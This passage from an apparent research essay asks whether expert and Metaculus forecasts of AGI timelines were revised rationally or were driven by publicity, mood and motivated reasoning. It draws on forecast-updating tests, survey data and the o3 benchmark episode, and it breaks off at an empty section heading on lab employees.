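Suppose news comes out that should move everyone's forecast by ten points, but only half of the group notices. The average forecast moves by five points, leaving an expected error of five points. Each point of revision therefore predicts one point of remaining error, which matches the formula when λ is one half. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive relationship between revisions and later errors in American professional forecasts of inflation from 1969 to 2010. Its size implied that forecasters went six to seven months between updates to their information.

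A group's average forecast can drift predictably even when its members update correctly or overreact to new information. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found that individual professional forecasters typically overreacted to information while the consensus underreacted. A slow slide in the Metaculus median for AGI would therefore not show that individual users updated too cautiously.

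Forecasts also seem to lag less when the news is more visible. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found little sign of the usual lag after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If AGI forecasters behave similarly, a lag is more likely after a technical result that few people read about than after the release of ChatGPT, which nearly everyone in the field saw within days.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

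The third test requires only the forecast probabilities. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) argues that a person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting more certain. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

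The proof takes one line of algebra. When a probability changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and conservation of expected evidence makes the average of p − q zero, so the whole expression averages zero.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, with uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

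Now take a forecaster who gives AGI by some fixed date a probability of 10%, then 20%, 35%, 30% and 55%.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.0100 | −0.0700 | 0.0800 |
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 | 0.0900 |
| 35% to 30% | 0.0025 | 0.0175 | −0.0150 |
| 30% to 55% | 0.0625 | −0.0375 | 0.1000 |
| Total | 0.0975 | −0.1575 | 0.2550 |

This forecaster moved a good deal and ended up less certain than at the start, so the excess is positive. This is only weak evidence of overreaction, because a rational forecaster's excess averages zero over many series but can be well above or below zero in any one of them. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for a single series starting at 10%, total movement would have to exceed 1.64 before we could rule out rational updating with 95% confidence. Total movement in this series is 0.0975, and it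 will be at most 0.40 even if the event now happens or becomes impossible.

The test also misses some errors. At 50% the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so a revision from there doesn't affect the result. The test would therefore miss the obvious mistake of someone who repeatedly moved from 50% to 75% on questions that resolved yes only half the time. It mainly detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. The correlation between revisions is probably better for detecting people who overreact to news and then correct themselves, and other tests are better for detecting a persistent drift towards one answer.

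A rational forecaster should expect no change, on average, in their probability, but this rule doesn't hold for odds, which are convenient for combining evidence. Suppose a forecaster at 80% is equally likely to move to 70% or 90%. The average probability stays at 80%, but the odds, which start at 4 to 1, average about 5.7 to 1 after the move. The average log odds also rise.

The test also doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster facing the right kind of uncertainty. A 20-year swing in the expected date would be strange from a forecaster who had always been sure of AGI within a decade, but not from one who had thought it might take centuries. To judge the swings, we need the variance of each forecast, which news reports of a median date rarely include.

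### What the tests show about similar forecasters

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so the habit seems to be a personal trait. Careless reporting can also produce excess movement, but only implausibly careless reporting would produce this much. Prices on a large sports betting exchange moved close to the justified amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes.

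Excessive movement in AGI forecasts is consistent with the slow revisions in Edwards' poker-chip experiments. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in a laboratory experiment and in betting and financial markets. The poker chips were strong evidence, while most AI news is much weaker and arrives every week. AGI forecasters may therefore have overreacted to individual benchmark scores and underreacted to the combined evidence from several years of scaling, and the two errors would partly mask each other in an aggregate forecast.

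The Metaculus study looked for momentum in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by testing whether a change in the community's median forecast one day predicted a change in the same direction the next. Scott Alexander had noticed that a forecast about a war fell almost every day, and suggested a mechanical explanation. If many people enter 80% before a piece of news and a few newcomers enter 10% each day after it, the combined forecast will fall for weeks even though nobody is changing their mind slowly.

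In general, one day's change in the median forecast predicted a slight reversal the next day. This is probably noise, since a few odd forecasts can move the median on a little-used question until later ones bring it back. The questions with the most forecasts perhaps showed weak momentum, with a correlation of about 0.1 (estimated by eye), which means that one day's change explains about 1% of the variation in the next. There was no momentum over two days. The study's author admitted having to "torture the data" to find any momentum, and was not fully convinced that it existed.

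This is mildly reassuring about Metaculus, but it's weak evidence about the site's AGI forecasts. The study used yes-or-no questions, so it left out the AGI questions, which forecasters answer with a date. And a forecast can have no momentum from one day to the next and still drift over several years, if forecasters are slow to accept some broad fact about AI.

### Did the AGI forecasts themselves drift?

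No one seems to have published an analysis that applies any of these tests to the Metaculus AGI questions. The scattered readings collected at the start allow only a crude version of Nordhaus' test.

| Question | Period | Change in median date | Compared with previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Early 2020 to Feb 2021 | 14 years earlier | – |
| Easier | Feb 2021 to 2022 | about 7 years later | reversed |
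| Easier | 2022 to 2023 | about 17 years earlier | reversed |
| Easier | 2023 to Oct 2025 | nearly 2 years later | reversed |
| Easier | Oct 2025 to second half of 2026 | 1 month earlier | reversed |
| Harder | 2022 to 2023 | about 26 years earlier | – |
| Harder | 2023 to Feb 2025 | 18 months earlier | continued |
| Harder | Feb 2025 to Jan 2026 | about 3.5 years later | reversed |
| Harder | Jan 2026 to second half of 2026 | 3 years earlier | reversed |

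Six of the seven changes that followed another change went in the opposite direction. If forecasters had been moving slowly towards a conclusion they could already foresee, most of these changes would have continued in the same direction. The pattern looks more like overshooting or noise. But the readings are unevenly spaced, the first comes from about twenty people, and journalists tend to report a forecast just after it has changed strikingly, which makes a later reversal more likely. The two questions also respond to the same news. So the table is some evidence against a long, predictable shift towards earlier dates, but it can't show that the forecasters overreacted.

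The easier question offers some early evidence on the second test. In 2023, forecasters had just moved its median from October 2042 to January 2026, about 17 years earlier, and the question has still not resolved. If it resolves on its current median date of September 2027, the 2023 forecast will have been about 20 months too early, roughly a tenth of the size of the revision, while the old forecast would have been 15 years too late. The revision would then have been mostly right but slightly too large. However, the question could still take much longer to resolve, and the 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that it would resolve after January 2026.

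The third test would barely register the changes since 2023. The probability that the harder question resolves by October 2031 was 50% in 2023, when that was the median date, and it has since gone above, below and above 50% again. The test is weakest near 50%. Almost all the excess would come from the one large jump between 2022 and 2023.

People argued at the time about whether an early part of that jump was predictable. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single model that could hold a conversation, play video games and control a robot arm, and the median on the easier question fell sharply. Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus users for reacting so strongly. In the comments on Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the users should have updated sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published.

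David Johnston, one of the question's forecasters, replied with a reason for not updating sooner. Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in a single system, and thought AI might be capable of each task long before one model did them all. Gato removed that doubt, and Johnston moved the date from 2034 to 2026. So at least this forecaster was surprised by what developers chose to build, which could not have been inferred just from knowing that the components existed. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast on the easier Metaculus question but a much weaker reason to revise a forecast of AGI.

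Kokotajlo's criticism also came after the event. Steinhardt's complaint about Hypermind's low MMLU forecast is stronger evidence of a predictable error, because it was on record before the result. Some forecasters in 2022 were clearly behind the available evidence on benchmarks, but it is much harder to establish whether they were decades behind on AGI.

### How individual forecasters revised

An aggregate forecast can change because different people are contributing to it, so tracking the same people over time is useful. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, charted forecasts from thirteen named people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself between 2023 and April 2026. The people include Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Todd, the AI company leaders Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and the sceptics Erdil and Besiroglu. All had published at least two dated forecasts,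 with some indication of uncertainty, for roughly the same milestone: AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

Most of these forecasters moved their AGI timelines earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Besiroglu moved his later. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their timeline moved it earlier again.

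A steady drift would not reverse direction twice in three periods. But three periods are too few to be good evidence of a hype cycle either. The forecasters' near-unanimity adds little evidence, since they read the same papers, test the same models and read each other's work. Some of the agreement may come from how FutureSearch built the chart. It rounded forecasts to four dates, so a revision made in January 2026 could appear under late 2025. People are also more likely to publish a second forecast when they have changed their minds.

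The chart's creator ended by admitting to a feeling about which way their own next revision would go, and reasoned that such a feeling is evidence that one should revise now. That is correct if the feeling means that one expects one's future forecasts, on average, to differ from the present one. But someone who extrapolates from other people's revisions could easily be wrong about which way the current forecasts are off. Someone who replied to the "just update all the way" post pointed out that a steady trend can come from counting the same evidence more than once. In that case the right correction is to move part of the way back, and jumping to where the trend seems to lead would make the error worse.

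The third test can use the probabilities that a few forecasters have published for fixed dates. Irpan's revision from 10% to 25% has an excess of 0.12, Cotra's from 15% to 35% has an excess of 0.14, and Greenblatt's reduction from 25% to 15% after GPT-5 has an excess of −0.05. The average is positive, as we would expect from overreaction. But Augenblick and Rabin recommend their statistical test only when total movement is at least 3, and these revisions add up to 0.0725, about one-fortieth of that.

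### Being surprised by what one expected

Carlsmith's essay describes how forecasters could revise their estimates in a predictable direction without noticing. It concerns the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI rather than the date of AGI, but the same mistake can affect both. Carlsmith had followed the research on scaling, expected language models to improve quickly, and had no particular theory about why they would stop. The models of 2023 therefore matched Carlsmith's explicit expectations, but on trying one, Carlsmith still had a strong feeling that all this was real and became more worried.

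The essay uses GPT-6, which did not yet exist, to show what is wrong with this. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But from a distance the capable GPT-6 is an abstraction, and they guess that it would raise their probability only to 20%, so they say 18% today. If the capable model arrives, as they expect, they will jump to 50%. On average, their probability will rise by 24 points, even if GPT-6 was exactly as likely to be frighteningly capable as they thought.

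Carlsmith made a mistake of this kind in a 2021 report that estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these estimates imply that someone looking at such a system would put the risk at only about 8% (5% divided by 65%). Carlsmith soon realised that someone in that position would be far more frightened than that, and more than doubled the 5% estimate.

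For AGI timelines, this is the most plausible way that vivid demonstrations could have made well-informed people update too much in 2023, or could have shown that they had updated too little before. The conservation rule alone doesn't settle which. Carlsmith usually trusts the later, closer view because it rests on more information. But his essay also describes someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, and who should ignore that feeling. A forecaster who shortened their timeline after an hour with ChatGPT could have been finally taking the evidence seriously, or could have been reacting like the nervous passenger.

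Some large revisions don't fit this account. Before 2026, most researchers and forecasters explicitly thought AI was unlikely to solve a major open mathematical problem within a year or two, so they had good reason to update when it did. Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number just to look consistent. If a forecast was badly wrong, the best response is to say "oops" and correct it, even when the evidence since then would not have justified so large a change. That is sound advice, but such corrections make the tests harder to interpret because they look the same in the data as overreactions to new evidence.

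### What a proper test would need

Conservation of expected evidence applies to an average over all the ways events could have gone, but we have seen only one. Larger models kept improving. If progress had stalled in 2022 instead, the same rational forecasters would have moved their dates later. Economists get around this problem by pooling many outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko, for example, used forecasts of five economic variables in twelve countries. AGI, however, will arrive at most once. Tracking separate probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2040 would give three series, but the same news would move all of them.

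A useful dataset would include the full distribution behind the Metaculus AGI questions on every date, so that researchers could calculate the probability of arrival by each fixed year. It would also follow the same forecasters throughout. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of 3, measured as the sum of squared changes in probability. Reaching that would take 300 revisions of ten percentage points, or 1,200 of five, preferably spread over many questions that don't all depend on the same AI results.

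LEAP comes closest to the right design because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it runs a survey every month, but the subject changes, with recent rounds covering topics such as robotics and security. LEAP would have to repeat its AGI question many times to produce enough data for the tests.

The forecasts being compared must also use the same definition and the same statistic. Cotra's revision came largely from a new view of what transformative AI would have to do, which isn't a response to news. Newspapers have also reported revisions that never happened. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that the Washington Post compared the project's old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. Several newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast on the project's website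 that used Lifland's assumptions. The project concedes that it had not displayed the comparable numbers prominently.

Researchers could test Carlsmith's explanation more directly, without waiting for AGI, by asking forecasters in advance how they would react to a specific breakthrough. A panel could estimate the probability of AGI by 2035 and the probability that a model will invent a training method as good as the best human one by the end of 2027. It could also say what its AGI estimate would be if the method appeared and if it didn't. If the method did appear and the panel's AGI estimate changed much more than it had predicted, with no other news to explain the difference, the demonstration itself would probably be the cause.

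## Did publicity and news coverage move expert forecasts?

If a vivid demonstration can move one forecaster too far, publicity might do the same to thousands. Psychologists have a well-tested explanation of how this could happen, but evidence that it happened to AI experts is harder to find because the biggest publicity events of the period were also technical advances.

### Why vivid claims seem probable

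People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K come to mind more easily than words like "make", and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters. The median guess was that each letter appeared first twice as often as third. Offering money for accuracy in another version of the experiment made no difference.

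Another of their experiments more closely resembles how people follow the news. Volunteers heard a list of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 volunteers who judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. A few famous AI announcements could outweigh a larger number of forgettable failures in the same way.

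AGI has no past examples to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of such one-off events by how easily they can imagine a story leading to them, and that one compelling story can make other outcomes harder to imagine. They did not test this idea, but they gave familiar examples, such as nuclear war seeming more likely after a film about it. They saw no reason to think that professional analysts or research psychologists were less prone to this bias. The *AI 2027* scenario, with its detailed path to superintelligence, is the kind of story they described.

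The same bias could have made earlier forecasts too long. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study that found managers on flood plains rarely worried about losses greater than those from recent floods. Few people in 2020 had used a machine that could hold a long, sensible conversation, so AGI may have seemed unlikely partly because it was hard to picture. Even if ChatGPT's vividness shortened forecasts, that wouldn't prove the new dates were less accurate than the old ones.

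### What the news said about AI

A company's announcement can reach an expert through newspapers, through social media or directly, and researchers have studied newspapers most. The Reuters Institute's 2018 project *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, the institute's director at the time, reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from academia.

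The same team thought British outlets tended to describe AI as a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" that could solve nearly any problem. Nielsen also cites a Canadian report that found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies that found that coverage had increased strongly and was largely positive in tone. But most of this research predates ChatGPT, so it describes coverage before the largest shift in forecasts.

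More recent studies found a more cautious press. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which found that reporting was more critical than people had assumed.

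*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compares 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Language models classified each article's tone and main lesson. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of the North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so the region's coverage was negative in general and slightly less so about AI.

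These results are weaker evidence against hype than they look. A warning that AI will soon take everyone's jobs is negative in tone, but it makes AGI seem just as close as a cheerful article would. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to dwell on both very good and very bad outcomes, and so to overrate the chances of both. To measure how strongly coverage encouraged shorter timelines, researchers would need to record how soon each article suggests that AGI will arrive. Vicsek and colleagues came closest to this. They found that the dailies focused more on current effects than on speculative futures, which suggests that ordinary reporting contained fairly little about AGI dates.

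### How the news reaches experts

AI experts probably rely less on newspapers than on each other. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) traced 20.9 million journal articles published between 2012 and 2019. Mainstream news outlets mentioned 3.3% of them, and Twitter users mentioned 27.5%. The 477,000 scientists the study identified on Twitter mostly shared work from their own fields, and the papers they shared were cited more than average. More than three quarters of their posts about papers covered research from other universities.

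An expert who follows colleagues therefore sees a wider and better-informed selection of research than a newspaper reader does, but it still leaves work out. Yang and colleagues found that uncited papers rarely appeared on social media, and these papers presumably include many failed or dull results. Their data end before 2020 and cover only journal articles, whereas AI companies often announce results on their own websites.

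Demonstrations are subject to stronger selection. Wiblin describes how social media filled up in December 2025 with games and apps that Anthropic's Claude had built from a single short prompt, over 10 or 20 hours of independent work. Suppose 10,000 people try this and post only their successes. There will be 100 posts if the model succeeds 1% of the time, and 5,000 if it succeeds half the time. Someone who reads ten of them will see much the same thing either way, and so will learn little about how reliable the model is. The sudden increase in such posts was more informative, because people's posting habits had probably not changed much since October.

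Experts also hear directly from the people who run AI companies. In early 2025, according to Wiblin, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two to three years. If experts had adopted these views, their forecasts should now be close to 2030, but the LEAP experts' conditional median in spring 2026 was 2050. LEAP's demanding definition of AGI is unlikely to explain a twenty-year gap.

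### Before and after ChatGPT

The median date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 researcher surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. By October 2023, researchers had seen nearly a year of both heavy publicity and technical progress since the release, including GPT-4. Because nobody was exposed to only one of them, we can't tell from this change how much each contributed.

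How much ChatGPT should have changed a forecast depends on what the forecaster already knew. OpenAI had published the main training method in March 2022, so a specialist in language models learned less from the release than a specialist in robotics. Under the updating hypothesis, those who already knew the method should have changed their forecasts less. Researchers could have checked this by comparing the two groups if the survey had recorded how closely each respondent followed language models before the release. But ChatGPT also showed that hundreds of millions of people might want such a product, which was news to specialists too. Irpan, for one, counted that demand as a reason to expect faster progress.

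### The o3 announcement

OpenAI's announcement of its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 allows a better comparison. The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. The two groups answered weeks apart instead of a year apart, so much less else could have happened in between.

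The o3 announcement had its clearest effect on forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics. The record score had been 2%, and OpenAI reported about 24% for o3. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The actual result was 40.7%, so the median must have risen from roughly 11% to roughly 51%.

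| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | Approximate median | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before o3 | 11% | 30 points too low |
| Forecasts after o3 | 51% | 10 points too high |
| Result | 40.7% | |

The announcement moved the median forecast by about 40 points, about a third more than the 30 that would have been right, but forecasters still ended up much closer to the truth. Epoch AI's own analyst made a larger error of the same kind. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50%, and later concluded that he had updated too much on o3.

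Forecasters may have overshot partly because they trusted a company's own figure. OpenAI had tested o3 itself, but the final result depended on Epoch AI's tests, where o3's best score was about 18.7%. A starting point five points too high could account for up to half of the ten-point error. Binksmith and colleagues describe a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software. OpenAI's 71.7% counted the best of five attempts, while the survey accepted only single attempts. Some forecasters started from that figure anyway, and the median forecast of 88% was about seven points too high.

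Different people answered before and after the announcement, and the news may have drawn in people who were already enthusiastic about AI. That could hardly explain all of the rise from 11% to 51%, but it makes the size of the overreaction uncertain.

The survey also asked about revenue and public concern, which could provide a further check. A high mathematics score is weak evidence of how many Americans will call technology the country's most important problem, so if forecasts of public concern also jumped after o3, a general change of mood would be a better explanation than the score. The published comparisons cover revenue and public concern but not the respondents' HLMI dates, which would have been the most useful comparison for AGI timelines.

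### Metaculus and the mood of 2025

The harder Metaculus question gives a longer record, but only from scattered dates. Wiblin reports that the question's median forecast was July 2031 at the start of 2025.

| Period | Technical news | Publicity | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Intense | About 26 years earlier |
| 2023 to start of 2025 | Steady progress, then the first reasoning models | AI stayed in the news | About 3 months earlier |
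| Start of 2025 to February 2025 | Forecasters absorbed o3 | Company leaders predicted AGI within years | About 15 months earlier |
| February 2025 to January 2026 | Benchmarks kept rising, but reasoning spread less than hoped | *AI 2027*, then disappointment with GPT-5 | About 3.5 years later |
| January 2026 to second half of 2026 | Capable coding agents, new mathematics | A new wave of excitement | 3 years earlier |

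In most of these periods, publicity and technical news would have moved forecasts in the same direction, so we can't separate their effects by timing. The second period is more informative because AI remained a major news story for nearly two years after the jump of 2022 and 2023, but the median forecast barely moved. If publicity alone kept pushing forecasts earlier, the median should have kept getting earlier.

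The publicity for *AI 2027* is also hard to fit with a simple hype explanation. Wiblin thinks the massive coverage of the scenario after its release in April 2025 definitely shifted the mood. But nine months after the release, the Metaculus median was well over three years later than it had been in February 2025. The coverage may have shortened forecasts for a few weeks in the spring, but these readings are too far apart to show that.

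The reaction to GPT-5 in August 2025 is better evidence that mood affected forecasts. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Wiblin's preferred measure of progress, combines about 40 benchmarks. It had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and GPT-5 was on trend despite its poor reception. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had meanwhile prepared an episode on why experts' timelines had grown longer, and later joked about its bad timing.

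Wiblin concludes that the mood around AI has swung wildly since 2021, "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved later while the mood was poor and earlier once the mood recovered, although the capability index rose throughout.

But forecasters also had technical reasons to expect AGI later, such as the limits of reasoning models. The *AI 2027* team's first model also didn't account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. Correcting this moved the team's dates one to two years later, for reasons unrelated to GPT-5's reception. Wiblin was not confident in his technical explanation of the wider shift, which could partly be a justification people found after their mood had changed.

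Even if mood caused the entire 2025 revision, an effect of that size would not explain the earlier shift. Proportional changes in the remaining wait are fairer to compare than changes in the date, because the same change in belief moves a distant median by more years. Between February 2025 and January 2026, the wait grew from about 5.2 years to 7.8, a factor of 1.5. Between 2022 and 2023, it shrank from 35 years to about 8, a factor of 4.4. On a logarithmic scale, the 2025 change was a little over a quarter of the size of the earlier one. Publicity around ChatGPT was much more intense, so its effect could have been larger, but attributing the whole shift to publicity requires assuming an effect several times stronger than any we can see in 2025.

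### Who changed their minds in LEAP

LEAP collected forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 before and after this swing in mood, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. Respondents rated the impact on Nate Silver's ten-point Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between the two rounds, the average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

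If media coverage had simply driven the forecasts, we would expect the opposite order. Rational updating fits better, especially since superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than specialists did in 2022.

Media influence could still explain this result if the groups followed different media. Experts and superforecasters probably read more AI newsletters, listen to more podcasts and try more new models than the public does, so they were more exposed to the excitement of early 2026. The general press was often critical and may have given the public little reason to raise its expectations. To rule this out, we would need to know what each panelist read.

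The changes were also small. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 points. The average change for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times then has a standard error of about 0.06 points, so their overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.13-point gap between experts and the public could more easily be due to chance.

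The technologies people compared AI to changed more noticeably. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

### How to separate publicity from information

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give AI experts the same new technical result, and randomly assign some of them to also read ten news stories that repeat it in vivid language without adding facts. Everyone would then forecast when AGI will arrive. Since both groups would have the same information, any difference in their average forecasts would come from the publicity. The researchers should ask again three months later, because the effect of vivid stories should fade as people forget them, while the effect of real information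 should last.

If forecasts varied as much as LEAP's did, the experiment would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on the impact scale. Only 264 experts and superforecasters in total answered LEAP's question twice.

Researchers could also use past events, with daily forecasts and a daily count of AI news stories. For each model release, they would estimate:

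revision = a × surprise + c × coverage + error

Here surprise is how far the model's scores exceeded forecasters' predictions, and coverage is the number of stories in the following week. If publicity had no effect of its own, c should be close to zero. But journalists may write more about a model because it has an important ability that the scores don't measure, which would make c positive even if every forecaster were rational. Releases that coincided with an election or a disaster would help separate these two explanations, because they got less coverage for reasons unrelated to AI.

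Panelists' explanations could show which sources influenced their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. If LEAP collects similar explanations whenever it repeats a question, researchers could check whether people who cite demonstrations and company statements revise their forecasts more than people who cite measurements, and whether they are more likely to reverse those revisions later.

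## Do researchers, funders and lab employees have motives to expect AGI soon?

Some forecasters have a personal stake in when AGI arrives. If AGI is close, a lab employee's shares should be worth more, a safety researcher's work is more urgent, and a foundation that prepared for AGI early looks far-sighted. These interests might have led people to shorten their timelines more than the evidence justified.

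### Motive, selection and information

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that leans towards a conclusion because the person wants to reach it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to be accurate use the methods of thinking they consider most appropriate, while people who want a particular answer favour the methods that seem most likely to produce it. But they can lean towards that answer only as far as they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it.

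That limit is weaker for AGI forecasts than for benchmark forecasts. It is hard to talk oneself into a benchmark forecast that will look silly in six months, but a forecast of AGI depends on definitions and assumptions that nobody can test yet, so wishes have much more room to influence it. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how values shape beliefs about risk, notes that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning too, and warns against seeing it only in people one disagrees with.

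Selection can produce the same pattern without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose half of all engineers expect AGI within 15 years, and those engineers are four times as likely as the rest to join an AGI company. Then 80% of its engineers will expect AGI within 15 years, even if working there never changes anyone's mind.

Insiders may also have shorter timelines because they have better information. They use new models before the public does and see experiments that their companies never publish.

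### Taylor's charge and the replies

Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued most forcefully that people have a motive to predict AGI soon. Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* claimed that funders give more money to people who promise results soon. Taylor cited the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019 and, by Taylor's account, went on to receive 1.3 billion euros from the European Union.

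Taylor also described two habits that shield short timelines from criticism. Some organisations keep their reasons secret because publishing them might help others build AGI, so outsiders can't check them. And AI researchers tend to dismiss critics who don't propose an alternative method, although a person can be right that a method is inadequate without having a better one. Despite using the word "scam", Taylor thought most of the distortion came from self-deception rather than lying, and did not rule out AGI within twenty years.

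Readers disputed this. One wrote that most people they knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, so business incentives were irrelevant. Another answered that nonprofits and universities also gain from calling a technology dangerous, because people then come to them for advice. The first reader thought one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. A third reply pointed out that long timelines were still the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom feared losing credibility and funding if the excitement collapsed.

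Secrecy can also be innocent. A physicist who thought an atomic bomb was feasible, for example, would have had good reason not to publish the details. As a sensible compromise, one commenter suggested publishing the whole forecast and saying roughly how much of it depends on reasons that must stay private.

Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, but still doubted that "AGI" was the right word for what was coming. Whatever their incentives, the boosters had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI.

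Taylor's argument alone does not explain the later shortening. The incentives Taylor describes already existed in 2019, when most researchers still had long timelines, so those incentives would need to have grown stronger or reached more people.

More recent critics focus on who supplies the evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that much of what outsiders know about AI's contribution to AI research comes from company researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise it. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks, so their errors may be correlated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which o3's score sharply moved forecasts, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for the test did not know this until the day OpenAI announced the score.

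### Safety researchers and funders

Safety researchers get more attention, donations and influence when AGI seems close. But many of them think AGI could kill them and everyone they know, which gives them a strong reason to hope it's far away. It's hard to tell from outside which motive is stronger.

Some safety campaigners also need a short timeline less than Taylor's argument implies. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to the development of the most advanced models, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a halt makes sense whether timelines are long or short. People are presumably still more likely to support a halt if they think the danger is near.

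A funder can become attached to the belief that justified its grants. Open Philanthropy at least examined that belief. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining a team there in 2019 that investigated the ideas behind the foundation's priorities, which someone summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Employees were checking their own employer's reasons for spending money, which was an obvious weakness. Yet the team's main work on timelines, Cotra's 2020 report, gave a median of 2050. A foundation looking for urgency would have wanted an earlier date, and Karnofsky said he preferred to err on the late side.

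### Lab employees

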